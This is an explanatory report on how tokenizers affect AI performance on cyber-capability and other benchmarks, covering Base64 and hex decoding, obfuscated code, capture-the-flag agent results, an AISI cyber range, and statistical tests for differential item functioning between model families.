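Many cybersecurity questions contain strings written for computers rather than people, such as encoded text, memory addresses and program code. Tokenizers built for ordinary text split some of these strings awkwardly, and one wrong character can make an answer wrong. In realistic cyber tests, however, the model can usually run ordinary programs from a command line to decode, compare and copy strings. Tokenization therefore probably matters most in short questions without tools. This is partly an inference, because no published study appears to have varied only the tokenizer on a cyber capability benchmark.

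### Where the exact strings are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. They cover finding and exploiting software flaws, web security, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The table lists strings that can occur in such tasks.

| String | Harmless example | When one character matters |
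|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal dump (bytes written as pairs of symbols) | 67 61 72 64 65 6e | The answer depends on the value of a particular byte |
| Encoded text | Z2FyZGVu | The item asks for the decoded text |
| Hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of some data) | 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592 | The model must match or write the whole hash |
| Memory address | 0x401113 | The model must tell two addresses apart |
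| Identifier (a name in a program) | total_count | The model must write code that uses the name |
| Source code | `if x < 10` | The symbol changes what the program does |

The one-character test gives different results for the same kind of string. Identifying a hash's type often requires only its length, so that question is a loose-string item. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, but misspelling the variable's name in one place can break the program.

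Errors in hashes are especially hard to detect because nothing inside a hash shows that a character is wrong, whereas a reader who sees "gardem" can guess the intended word.

### An encoded word

Base64 is a common way to write any data in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns three bytes into four characters, as the documentation for GNU's *base64* library explains. The first half of the word "garden" works like this:

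| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three letters | g, a, r |
| The letters as bytes | 01100111 01100001 01110010 |
| The same 24 bits in groups of six | 011001 110110 000101 110010 |
| Each group as a number | 25, 54, 5, 50 |
| Each number as a Base64 character | Z2Fy |

The second half, "den", becomes ZGVu, so the whole word is Z2FyZGVu. Suppose a tokenizer cuts this into Z2·FyZ·GVu. The middle token spans the two groups and holds all eight bits of the r, but only four of the a and six of the d. To decode those last two letters, the model has to combine information from neighboring tokens.

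The encoding also changes with the word's position in the text. Equals signs fill out an incomplete last group.

| Text | Base64 in groups of four |
|---|---|
| garden | Z2Fy ZGVu |
| #garden | I2dh cmRl bg== |
| a garden | YSBn YXJk ZW4= |
| my garden | bXkg Z2Fy ZGVu |

A model that had only memorized Z2FyZGVu would find it in the last row but not in the two middle rows. Base64 itself causes this difficulty, which would remain even if every character were its own token. The tokenizer can add to the difficulty because the characters around a group affect where the token boundaries fall.

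Hexadecimal uses two symbols per byte, so "garden" is written 67617264656e. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left would cut this into 676·172·646·56·e, which splits three of the six bytes between tokens. Putting a space after every byte, as many programs do, prevents these splits.

### Decoding text without tools

*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from late 2025, asked models to encode and decode 1,700 strings without tools and with little or no reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of answers exactly right. Its score rose to 91.6% when answers needed only 95% similarity to the correct text, so many of its failures were near misses.

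Most of the models could encode common words and technical phrases, but random strings were harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 42% of the time and decoded them 58% of the time. No model correctly encoded the random strings of about 1,700 characters or more. Segmentation could be a cause even though each model used one tokenizer throughout, because a tokenizer may cut random text into less familiar pieces. Random strings also lack meaningful context that a model could use to correct a mistake, and the longest ones allow many more chances for error.

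Current Claude, GPT and Gemini models rarely fail at simple decoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), each decoded at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones.

An experiment with older models gives better evidence about why some encodings are harder than others. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted the same 501 texts in nine ways and measured how many more tokens each version took than the original. Four of the methods can be done by hand, including the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, and Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a five-letter string of As and Bs.

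| Method | "garden" becomes | Tokens compared with plain text | GPT-4o, exactly right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | jdughq | 2.48 times | 66% | 98% |
| Atbash | tziwvm | 2.44 times | 12% | 92% |
| Morse code | --. .- .-. -.. . -. | 6.90 times | 81% | 96% |
| Bacon | AABBAAAAAABAAABAAABBAABAAABBAB | 7.93 times | 0% | 0% |

The Caesar and Atbash ciphers both replace each letter with another and take almost the same number of tokens, yet GPT-4o was far better at Caesar. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, in which the three-place Caesar cipher is much more common, and familiarity probably does explain much of it. GPT-4o also did best on Morse code, despite its high token count, so the number of tokens can't explain the scores.

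The comparison between Morse and Bacon is weaker evidence for the effect of familiarity. Morse normally has a space between letters, but the Bacon texts had no spaces, so tokens could easily cross the groups of five characters that each encode a letter. Bacon may therefore have been hard because it was rare, because the tokenizer split it badly, or both. The models could also write no more than 1,536 tokens, and the Bacon texts averaged 760, which left little room to decode them letter by letter. The token counts came from GPT-4's tokenizer, but GPT-4o uses a different one.

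Reasoning nearly removed the difference between Caesar and Atbash. With one solved example of each cipher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 90% on Caesar and 88% on Atbash, while GPT-4o scored 90% and 17%. But o4-mini still scored zero on Bacon.

### Reading binary code

Text tokenizers are even less suited to compiled programs than to Base64. *Binary BPE* (2025) explains that the programs' raw bytes lack the word boundaries and regular patterns of language. Researchers usually give models disassembly instead, the program's machine instructions written out as text. *BinMetric* (2025) tested models on 1,000 binary-analysis questions of six kinds and found strong potential but also significant problems, though such scores don't separate reading errors from gaps in knowledge.

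In *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models*, Mostafa, Arefin and Mulder (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled tokenizer experiment in security. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on 80,000 disassembled functions, changing only the tokenizer. The models had to predict the types of data a function takes in and returns. They tested byte-pair encoding, Unigram and WordPiece, which resembles byte-pair encoding but favors pairs that are frequent relative to their parts.

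| Vocabulary size | Byte-pair | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 82.4% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| 25,000 | 85.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| 35,000 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| 128,000 | 85.2% | 83.7% | 76.9% |

Llama's original tokenizer scored 84.9%. Unigram did worst at three of the four vocabulary sizes, although it needed the fewest tokens, about two per instruction. WordPiece's score fell at a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens and recovered at 128,000, which suggests that training runs varied by several points for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer. The gap between byte-pair encoding and Unigram is more convincing because it appears at every size.

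Mostafa and colleagues also replaced each memory address with a short label such as addr1 and converted hexadecimal numbers to decimal. For this task, a model needs to know whether two addresses are the same, but not their values. The change raised Llama's score with its own tokenizer only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.7%. It raised the score of BART, a smaller model, from 66.4% to 81.4% with the 35,000-token Unigram vocabulary. The harm from awkward strings can thus vary widely with the combination of model and tokenizer.

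As with the chemical tokens added to Llama 3, this is evidence about what a model learns in training, not about how much a finished model would improve with different token boundaries.

### Obfuscated names

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, making it hard to understand without changing what it does. The simplest method replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones. This changes the tokens, but it also removes information, because a reader who sees `qzx` instead of `total_price` can't infer from the name what the variable holds.

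The loss of meaning in identifier names seems to matter a good deal. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), removing meaningful names made models worse at summarizing code and even at predicting its output, which shouldn't depend on names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes earlier work on small code models in which misleading names hurt performance more than random strings did. If unfamiliar tokens were the main problem, we would expect random strings to hurt more.

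*More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) treats detecting obfuscated names in code and proposing sensible replacements as separate tasks. Across 175,864 pieces of code, models were best at detecting obfuscated names when they could inspect the surrounding files themselves, and best at proposing replacements when they received a fixed selection of related code. Both tasks depend on context as well as on reading the name. The study left long random names, where a tokenizer effect seems most likely, to future work.

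*TokDrift* (2025) changes how code is tokenized while preserving what the code does. It applies this method to ordinary programming tasks such as fixing bugs, but not to cyber capability tests.

### Short questions and tasks with a command line

A cybersecurity question answered without tools tests a model's knowledge and its ability to reason from the prompt. An agentic task lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. Many agentic tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag.

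Dynastic, a public challenge for beginners, shows how access to tools changes the effect of tokenization. It encrypts a message by moving each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero, so "garden" becomes "gbtgis". Without tools, the model has to identify every letter, count its position and move it back. With a command line, it can write a short program to do this without error. The model still has to understand the cipher, but as with DNA files, the tokenizer hardly matters if the program reads the message directly.

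A low score on an agentic test may come from problems with tools and have nothing to do with the model's knowledge or its handling of characters. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that models did better on questions about the required knowledge than earlier systems had done on actual challenges. In one earlier set of runs, many failures happened because the model's computer lacked software libraries that the model couldn't install.

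Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested the effect of changing the code in agentic tasks. They took 16 challenges written in Python and made 23 altered versions of each, all solvable in the same way as the original. Thirteen model configurations attempted every version five times, with a command line, Python and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

| Change to the code | Runs solved |
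|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| All names replaced | 97.3% |
| Useless code and comments added in several forms | 64.0% |
| Useless code and comments added, original names replaced | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation, including compressed code and encrypted text | 28.4% |

The 98.0% is high partly because Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that strong models could already solve. More importantly, replacing every name, sometimes with random strings in several languages, reduced performance by less than one point. The new names must have produced very different tokens, so agents with tools seem to tolerate changes in identifier tokens well, at least in short programs.

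Heavy obfuscation produced much larger losses, but also changed far more than the tokens. Models that succeeded usually recognized that the code was compressed and wrote a program to decompress it, rather than trying to read the compressed text. In one failed attempt, the model used much of its token limit before correcting a mistake in its decompression program.

Running out of tokens accounted for 97.9% of all failures, while repeated wrong flags accounted for only 1.1%. A miscopied flag counts as wrong, so models rarely failed by submitting one. Misread characters could still have contributed to the other failures by causing extra work. A misread character usually produces a wrong answer in a short question, but in an agentic task it may produce an error message, and the model can then use more tokens to find and correct the mistake.

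More recent results also suggest that odd formats no longer stop strong models. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that models solved nearly all the binary-exploitation challenges in the qualifying round of DiceCTF, a difficult competition, although this category had long relied partly on deliberately odd formats. Digital Today reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 finished a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

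### AISI's Zero Energy test

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack rather than one isolated task. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range representing a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in AISI's test.

In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated technical problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

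The models worked from a Linux command line without internet access, human help, hints or login details, and AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack might be. The network had automated protection but no people responding to the intrusion, and one of its standard Windows protections was off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

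The two models had to recover the password hash of a particular administrator account, which is an exact string. They also had to write working code to build and repair their own tools. Both models finished despite any trouble the tokenizer caused.

The 23 successes put a rough limit on how often character errors could have ruined a run. If each run had the same independent chance *p* of failing for any reason, the chance of 23 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)²³, which falls below 5% when *p* is above about 12%. Assuming the two models were about equally reliable, character errors would probably ruin less than about 12% of runs under these conditions.

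This limit doesn't apply to errors that the models noticed and corrected, or to the same models working without tools. Programs may have handled most of the long strings, so a model could succeed on the range and still score poorly on a short question that requires decoding a string unaided. Both successful models came from OpenAI, so the result can't show whether another family's tokenizer would be a greater handicap.

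When every run succeeds, a small tokenizer effect can't show up in the success rate, but it might show up in the time and tokens used. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra in the median run. That difference alone isn't evidence of a tokenizer effect, since the newer model may have been better at planning or security research. To check for one, an evaluator would have to search the logs for commands that failed because of a miscopied string and count the tokens each model used to recover.

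## Testing statistically whether an item favours a model family

Only test results can show whether equally able models from two families perform differently on the items an audit picks out. An evaluator with item-by-item results from many models can check this with the Mantel-Haenszel test or logistic regression, two general statistical methods that testing researchers adapted to detect differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of people. For dangerous-capability tests, there are usually so few models that either method can only suggest which items deserve a closer look. Neither method can show that the tokenizer caused a difference.

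### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The evaluator sorts the models into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and then compares the families within each band. For example, families A and B might each have 40 models in every band.

| Ability band | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 28 | 6 | 34 | 2.43 |
| Middle | 24 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 2.25 |
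| High | 34 | 6 | 28 | 12 | 2.43 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the middle band, they are 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 for family A and 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67 for family B, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The test combines the bands into a common odds ratio, α, where *n* is the number of models in a band (here 80):

α = Σ(A right × B wrong ÷ *n*) ÷ Σ(A wrong × B right ÷ *n*)

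α = (5.1 + 7.2 + 5.1) ÷ (2.1 + 3.2 + 2.1) = 17.4 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 2.35

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here, the odds of a right answer are about 2.35 times as high for models in family A as for equally able models in family B.

To see whether chance could explain this, the evaluator calculates how many right answers family A would be expected to get if the item worked identically for both families. The expected number is 9 + 20 + 31 = 60, but family A got 70. Under the same assumption, the variance of A's total is 12.13, so the test statistic is (10 − 0.5)² ÷ 12.13 ≈ 7.4. If the models were independent, a value this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

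Testing organizations often convert α to the delta scale:

Δ = −2.35 × ln α = −2.35 × 0.855 ≈ −2.0

The 2.35 in this formula is a fixed constant and matches the odds ratio only by coincidence. A negative result means the item is harder for family B.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) classifies DIF as negligible, moderate or large. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives the cutoffs as absolute values of 1.0 and 1.5, but the full ETS rule also requires a large effect to be significantly greater than 1.0 in absolute value. The estimate of −2.0 in this example has a standard error of about 0.70, so it is only 1.4 standard errors beyond the 1.0 cutoff, and the rule requires about 1.65. The item therefore counts as moderate. With the same proportions, it would count as large if each family had about 53 models per band.

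### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the matching score directly instead of dividing it into bands. If *P* is the chance of a right answer, *S* is the score, and *F* is 0 for family A and 1 for family B, the model is

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*F* + β₃*SF*

The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF, a difference in log odds that is the same at every level of ability, and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF, a difference that changes with ability. With the three bands in the example scored −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is about −0.85 and β₃ is zero. Since *e*^0.85 is about 2.35, the two methods agree.

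The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression can disagree when the DIF is non-uniform. Suppose family B does worse than family A in the low band (6 right answers to A's 12), equally well in the middle band (20 each), and better in the high band (34 to 28). The common odds ratio is then exactly 1, so the Mantel-Haenszel test detects no DIF, although the families differ in two of the three bands. Logistic regression would detect the difference between bands through β₃. A tokenizer effect could well be non-uniform, because strong models can often spell a string out before answering and weak ones often fail when they try.

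### When the matching score is biased

Both methods assume that models with the same score have the same ability. If the tokenizer affects many items in the test, it also affects the score, so the comparison can be wrong.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrate the problem with five items and two groups. Three items work identically for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumes the fifth item is fair and uses it as the anchor, which puts the two groups' scores on a common scale. The second group then seems more able by 0.8, and the three fair items seem harder for it by 0.8. This mistaken account and the correct one predict the same answers, so the data can't show which is right.

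Some methods avoid choosing an anchor by assuming that most items are fair. This works in Wallin and Huang's example because the median item has no DIF. It would fail in a test with two fair prose items and three DNA items, each 0.8 harder for family B. The median item would be a DNA item, so the analysis would treat the DNA items as fair and wrongly flag the prose items as favouring family B.

Another common approach is purification, in which the analyst removes flagged items from the matching score and repeats the test. Wallin and Huang caution that this works only if the remaining items are fair. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared translated versions of tests on about 100 models. They instead chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

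To test for tokenizer effects, the evaluator can use the audit to choose anchor items. Prose items are natural candidates because they contain no strings that tokenization could obscure. However, if family B has as much knowledge of general biology as family A but less knowledge of DNA sequences, matching the families on prose items will leave differential item functioning on the DNA items that has nothing to do with tokenization.

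Stewart and colleagues found that the choice of matching score could change the result almost completely. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they can carry them out. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items when they matched models on the overall score, but only one when they matched separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

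When models were matched by their scores within each of seven kinds of harm, the test flagged two cybercrime items and none of the chemical and biological ones. The narrower scores may have removed false alarms, but they may also have hidden real differences, because a family that is weak on most items in a narrow group also gets a low matching score. Evaluators should report results with both a broad and a narrow score.

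Two groups of models can have a large gap in average pass rates without DIF. In the same study, closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open models passed 50.7%, but neither method flagged any items for this comparison.

### A study of five model families

In the most detailed study of DIF between model families, Zheng and Yang asked whether family effects could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. They used existing answers to five ordinary benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning tasks; HellaSwag, which tests predicting how a passage continues; and WinoGrande, which tests identifying what an ambiguous word refers to. The benchmarks had between 1,267 and 14,042 items, with answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models.

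Zheng and Yang sorted models into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families by name. Many models had been uploaded by the same person or organization, so they kept at most five per owner in each family. They split the owners in half and used the models from each half to select items for scoring the other. This prevented an owner's models from influencing the choice of items used to score them.

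A single ability score would not have been enough, because a model can be good at law and bad at mathematics. Zheng and Yang therefore used a statistical method that finds the main patterns in a table of right and wrong answers. It described each model by its position on 8 to 128 patterns, depending on the benchmark. They chose the number by how well it predicted answers they had held back, without using the family labels. They then fitted the model

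ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = η + *b* + δ

where η is the prediction from the model's abilities, *b* is the easiness of the item, and δ is any remaining advantage or disadvantage of the model's family on that item. An item's DIF was the difference between its highest and lowest δ across the five families.

In each half, they kept the 50% of items with the least DIF, balanced by subject and easiness, and used these to score the models in the other half. They then compared pairs of models from different families and owners whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point. The table shows how often the lower-scoring model scored higher on the selected items. For comparison, they also scored the models on 1,000 random subsets of the same length and balance of subjects and easiness.

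| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random subsets (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the high-DIF items reversed the order of 30.9–47.1% of near-tied model pairs, far more than removing items at random. On WinoGrande, removing them had no more effect than removing random items. The overall rankings changed little on any benchmark, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. The result therefore matters only when comparing models with very similar scores.

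Family differences explain only part of the reversals. In the four affected benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random subsets. For pairs from different families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Adjusting for ability with a different statistical method reduced the total excess over random subsets on those benchmarks to between 7.5 and 23.1 points.

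The family effects on individual items were partly repeatable. Of the items in the top 20% for DIF in one half of the owners, 31.5–38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. This was true even on WinoGrande, so repeatable DIF does not necessarily change rankings.

No model family benefited consistently from using only low-DIF items. For example, one set of Gemma models gained an average of 2.04 points on MMLU but lost an average of 0.51 points on HellaSwag. This counts against the idea that ordinary benchmarks generally favor one developer's models.

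Zheng and Yang also looked for what the high-DIF items had in common. They paired 250 of them with 250 similar items with less DIF, then had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 label the content of each item without being told which group it came from. None of the ten yes-or-no labels, which included factual knowledge, wordplay, and code or structured text, met their criteria for a difference. The largest gap, for questions about space or time, was 9.6 points in one model's labels and 0.8 in the other's. No label covered how the text was tokenized or whether the answer depended on exact characters, so the comparison neither supports nor rules out a tokenizer effect.

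### Adding token measures

To test for a tokenizer effect more directly, the evaluator can check whether the items that are unusually hard for a family are also the ones its tokenizer cuts in a less favorable way. For each item *i*, let δᵢ be the difference in log odds between families B and A at equal ability, and let *x* be one of the measures from the audit. The regression is

δᵢ = κ + λ(*x*ᵢB − *x*ᵢA) + error

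For example, *x* could be 1 if a token crosses the edge of a restriction site and 0 if none does. If λ were −0.85, such a token would lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 60% to about 39%. If λ is close to zero, that measure explains little of the DIF.

This regression is less sensitive to the choice of anchor than testing items one at a time. In Wallin and Huang's example, choosing the wrong anchor shifted every item's estimated DIF by the same 0.8. The constant κ absorbs such a shift, so λ stays the same. This holds exactly only when all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well.

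With more than two families, the evaluator can fit all the answers at once:

ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = θ + *b* + λ*x*

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's easiness, and *x* is the item's measure under the model's tokenizer. Because *b* captures everything about the item that affects all models equally, such as its length, λ depends on differences between tokenizers on the same item. The *CharBench* correlations could not be used to compare tokenizers in this way.

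In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed how features of a question's text relate to its difficulty, and let the effect of one feature, the depth of reasoning required, vary with the model's ability. Replacing λ with λ₀ + λ₁θ lets us test in the same way whether the effect of a token measure changes with ability. A negative λ₀ with a positive λ₁ would mean that poor tokenization hurts strong models less than weak ones.

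Multiple-choice tests need a further adjustment for guessing. A model can't do much worse than 25% on four-option questions, so weak models' scores can't drop much, and these models can seem less sensitive to a feature than they are. In a simulation with no true link between ability and sensitivity, Paquin and Jain found that this limit alone could produce a strong correlation between the two.

Token measures are unlikely to explain most of the variation in difficulty between items. Across MMLU, Paquin and Jain's nine text features together explained only 3.57% of it, and a program that processed the whole text of each question could predict only about 13%.

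Other item properties can also create differences between models, and the regression should include them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found that some models did better when the correct answer was "Yes" and others when it was "No", and found similar differences between option letters. Two of the 1,348 models they studied differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing the estimated effect of these answer categories moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. If most of the DNA items in a test had the answer "No", a difference between models on "No" items could look like a tokenizer effect.

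### Too few models and too few items

These methods work best with hundreds of models, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities may have only a few recent ones from each developer. If the invented example had a quarter as many models in roughly the same proportions, the common odds ratio would still be about 2.35, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 7.6, which is compatible with no DIF or with a very large effect. Even Stewart and colleagues had only 11 Anthropic models, an average of fewer than four per band.

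Small groups can also make the test impossible to compute. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the Mantel-Haenszel test gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of item and language because some groups were too small or empty. A band in which every model answers correctly, or every model fails, adds nothing to either sum in the formula. Running each model several times makes its score more precise but doesn't add models to the comparison.

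Sets of hazardous items are also often small. A model that would get half of all possible items right could easily score 40% or 60% on a set of 30, so many models would end up in the wrong ability band. If family A is stronger on average, its models will tend to be more able than family B models with the same scores, so a fair item can seem to favor family A.

Testing many items also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 400 fair items would flag about 20 by chance. Stewart and colleagues guarded against this by simulating 5,000 sets of answers with no DIF and flagging an item only if its DIF statistic exceeded the largest value in nearly all of those simulations.

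Items can also be related to each other, for example by sharing an author or a template. Paquin and Jain tested whether their nine text features affected difficulty differently in science and non-science questions. Five seemed to when the analysis treated all the items as independent, but only one did under their strictest test, which accounted for the grouping of questions into 57 subjects.

### Models that are not independent

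Related models often make the same mistakes, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few original ones. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of base family and size.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* models come in groups of *m*, and the answers within a group have a correlation of ρ after matching on ability, the effective number of models is

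*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 40 models per family in each band come from eight base models with five variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of models is then 40 ÷ 3, or about 13. The confidence interval for the common odds ratio widens to about 0.9 to 6.5, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. An evaluator should keep one variant of each base model, or use a method that treats related models as a group.

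It's also unclear what larger population the models represent. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be, or whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. It is therefore safest to apply a DIF result only to the models in the study.

### What a family label includes

Even a large, repeatable difference between families could come from training rather than the tokenizer, since a family's models share both. If family B's developer used less DNA text in training, its models might do badly on the same long DNA strings that its tokenizer cuts awkwardly. Token measures would then predict errors that tokenization didn't cause. Adding more models from family B would not separate the two explanations, because they would have the same tokenizer and the same gap in their training.

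Family labels can also combine models with different tokenizers. Zheng and Yang put every model with "llama" in its name in one family, although early Llama models and Llama 3 use different tokenizers. To study tokenization, an evaluator should group models by tokenizer and, where possible, include several families that share the same tokenizer. The effective sample size for λ is then closer to the number of different tokenizers than to the number of models. With only two tokenizers, any other consistent difference between the groups could explain the result.

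## Re-encoding items to isolate the tokenizer

Experiments on a single model can help separate the tokenizer's effect from everything else that a model family shares. In re-encoding, the evaluator presents the same item in a different segmentation or notation and checks whether the score changes. A clear gain is fairly good evidence that the usual tokens were lowering the model's score. A fall is harder to interpret, because models also do worse on unfamiliar input. Apart from one test with malicious requests, the published experiments described here used harmless tasks.

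### Three designs

The merged toy vocabulary splits the restriction-enzyme string CAGAATTCCGTGAATTCA into C·A·GAATTC·C·G·TG·A·ATTC·A, which breaks up the second GAATTC site. If a model miscounts the sites, an evaluator could test in three ways whether those splits caused the error.

One way to isolate the tokenizer is to bypass it and feed the model C·A·GAATTC·C·G·T·GAATTC·A. The tokenizer would never produce this segmentation, but every token in it belongs to the vocabulary and the text is identical. Another way is to change the text, for example by putting a space between every two letters, so that the tokenizer splits it differently. The last is to train two models that differ only in their tokenizers and compare their answers.

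| Design | Access needed | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens, identical text | Ability to supply token numbers directly | Unfamiliar token sequences, usually longer input |
| Spaces or separators | Ordinary text access | The same, plus the added characters themselves |
| Matched models | Data and computing power to train models | The amount of text each model sees, and what it learns from it |

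Anyone can feed different tokens to an open model because its files include the vocabulary and the network. Services for commercial models usually accept only text, so an outside evaluator has to use separators unless the developer cooperates.

Token counts can show whether the separators worked. If a tokenizer never joins text across a space, 18 spaced letters need at least 18 tokens, so a count of exactly 18 means that each letter has its own token. *Watermark Claims Under Test* found that Claude's tokenizer merges a space after a word into the next word. A space after a number takes its own token, so spaced digits would probably take about twice as many tokens as spaced letters.

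### Different tokens for identical text

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues gave three open models the same text split into different tokens. One version split the usual tokens further at random, and another split everything into single characters. The table shows how much of their usual performance the models retained on average across 20 benchmarks. It also shows their scores on one of these benchmarks, the academic test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

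| Model | Retained, random cuts | Retained, single characters | MMLU, usual tokens | MMLU, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 30.4% |

Qwen2.5 did surprisingly well, given that the models had never trained on such input. Performance generally fell further as the cuts became finer. All three models lost less performance when they wrote a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing an answer benefits from its own recent words, which it produces in normal tokens.

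They then looked for tasks where different tokens might help and tested Llama 3.1 8B on four of them. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right, and for the other tasks they used single characters.

| Task | Questions | Usual tokens | Alternative tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 1,001 | 66.5% | 73.5% | 7.0 points |
| Write words whose initials spell an acronym | 3,594 | 49.7% | 57.4% | 7.7 points |
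| Choose the right description of some code | 4,800 | 68.6% | 82.9% | 14.3 points |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 1,000 | 36.5% | 70.2% | 33.7 points |

The arithmetic result is the most convincing. The usual tokens for 8492079913 are 849·207·991·3, and the alternative is 8·492·079·913. Both have four tokens, so the text, input length and amount of computation stayed the same and only the position of the cuts changed.

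The gain in describing code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling, but a person can usually tell what a program does without examining individual letters. Splitting the input into single characters also makes it much longer, so the model does more computation, and the experiment didn't control for this.

Single characters also didn't help with every task that involves spelling. CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, tests whether models can manipulate letters, words and sentences. Llama's score on it fell by 15.3 points with single characters. The word and sentence questions may account for some of the fall, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that finer tokenization will help just because an item depends on exact characters.

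### Why a gain is stronger evidence than a fall

Re-encoding can have two opposite effects:

change in score = benefit of better cuts − cost of unfamiliar input

If the score rises after re-encoding and nothing else has changed, the new token boundaries must have helped more than their unfamiliarity hurt. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new boundaries may be worse, or they may be better but too unfamiliar to the model for the benefit to show.

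Zheng and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can mistake unusual tokenization for a spelling error. They showed Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into single characters. The model identified the misspelled word only 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It still recognized words split into single characters, getting 92.0% right when asked to repeat them and correct any typos.

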